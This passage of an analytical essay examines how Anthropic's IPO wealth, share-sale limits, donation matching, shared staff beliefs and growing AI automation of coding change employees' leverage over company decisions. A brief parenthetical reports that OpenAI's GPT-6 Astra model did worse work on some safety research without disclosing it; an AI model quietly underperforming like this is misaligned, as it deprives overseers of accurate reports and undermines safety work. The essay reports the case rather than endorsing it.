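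At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and about 600 early ones had more than $100 million. There were about 5,300 employees in all, so the typical one had much less than the average, probably roughly $10 million.

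This money should make it easier for staff to leave or object, because people who can live on their savings have less to fear from losing a job. It also makes staff harder to win back after an unpopular decision. A raise of $200,000 may matter to someone with a mortgage, but probably not to someone with $10 million. It therefore becomes very expensive to make up for a damaged mission with higher pay, as employers do in the models.

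But employees can't sell all their shares at once. Those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares sells as much as possible on the first day and keeps $9 million. If a public protest cut the share price by 5%, the employee would lose $450,000. After the second sale, the same fall would cost $275,000. Resigning wouldn't avoid the loss, because the employee would still own the shares. So wealth makes staff freer to criticize the company only as they sell their shares. Until then, they are in much the same position as Landier's implementer with a large bonus for success.

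Anthropic matches some of its employees' donations of shares. For relatively early employees, the match is three to one on up to half their holdings. For later employees, it is one to one on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $20 million in shares pledges half, the employee keeps $10 million and charities can expect $40 million. If the match is also in shares, a 5% fall in the share price would then cost the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million.

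An employee who plans to donate their shares, and wants nothing for themselves, could still have a strong reason to want the company to do well. An employee with no shares has nearly the same reason if their colleagues donate to causes they also support. This gives altruistic staff a motive to go along with commercially attractive decisions, and they may find that motive easier to justify than greed. It wouldn't sway anyone who thought a decision seriously raised the risk of human extinction, because a disaster would do far more harm than the donations could do good.

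Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*, Kanchwala relays a New York Times report that many employees planned to buy family homes and support relatives, and that some were considering donations worth millions.

Anthropic has tried to keep out people who come for the money. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. This is a weak test, because a candidate who cares only about money can easily give the right answer. Lower pay would be a better test, but employees' options let them buy shares for $2.91 on average, and those shares were worth $83 at the listing. Whatever they expected when they joined, few early employees can have ended up worse off than they would have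 elsewhere.

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. At the start of December, it was still too early to tell. If shares have been keeping people at the company, resignations should rise after the earnings report, when staff can sell much more, even if the company does nothing controversial. Resignations after a disputed decision, especially by people who still have shares to sell, would be better evidence that staff are protecting the mission. The share price may also affect when people leave. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but according to Nolan it had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28.

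### How alike staff beliefs are

In August, Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public about what AI would soon be able to do. *The AI expectations gap*, published in October, reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 39% of American adults did. Two employees chosen at random would give the same answer 84% of the time, compared with 52% for two members of the public.

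A leader who holds the majority view therefore agrees with about nine in ten of these employees. In Landier and colleagues' example, where the evidence is right 60% of the time, a leader stops following unwelcome findings once agreement with staff passes a certain level. Anthropic would be well above that level if its staff and leaders agreed as closely about which projects to pursue.

But people who agree about how fast AI will improve can disagree about what to do. Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI could soon become extremely dangerous, but only one of them left. A better measure would compare how many staff and how many leaders would support a particular decision, such as delaying the next model by six months.

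The survey also can't show why employees agree. They may have seen research that the public hasn't, or people who expected rapid progress may have been more likely to apply. Employees may also have come to think alike after they joined. Underestimating current models doesn't fully explain the public's lower expectations, because employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do.

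### When models do the implementing

Staff influence leaders largely because leaders need them to carry out decisions, and that need may be shrinking. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) took its headline figure from an Anthropic filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

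Suppose an unpopular change of project makes people do 40% less work. If people do all the work, output falls by 40%, and leaders gain from the change only if each unit of the new work is worth at least 67% more than a unit of the old. If models do 80% of the work and their output doesn't change, total output falls by only 8%. The new work then needs to be worth only 9% more, so the staff's reluctance matters much less even though they are as committed as before.

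Automation also makes a mission less likely to pay for itself. In Besley and Ghatak's model of a firm under commercial pressure, halving the extra effort that motivated staff provide would raise the share of motivated workers needed to sustain the mission from 49% to 99%. AI models may help managers check people's work, which would make it easier to detect a hidden slowdown like the one proposed in the March post.

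These examples assume that models can make up for what people don't do. If a person has to approve every important change, reviewers who work 40% more slowly could cut output by 40%, whether people or models write the code. Each engineer also directs far more work than before, so one refusal can delay more work. Fried reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million. If revenue fell in proportion to staff numbers, losing 1% of staff would cost Anthropic about $350 million a year. The immediate loss would probably be much smaller, because customers could keep paying for models Anthropic had already trained.

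Automation may therefore take influence away from the many people who write code and concentrate it in the few who decide what the models work on and whether the results are good enough. Such people would be hard to replace. But leaders would have fewer people to persuade, and could choose them more carefully for their agreement with the company's plans. In 2026, Google's managers might simply have given a model the security feature that nine engineers refused to build in 2018. (Models aren't always reliable implementers either: in November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.)

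Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on this. The closer the company gets to its goal, the less it will need its staff's cooperation. Employees who might one day want to refuse to go further therefore have a reason to settle the limits now, while the company still needs them.
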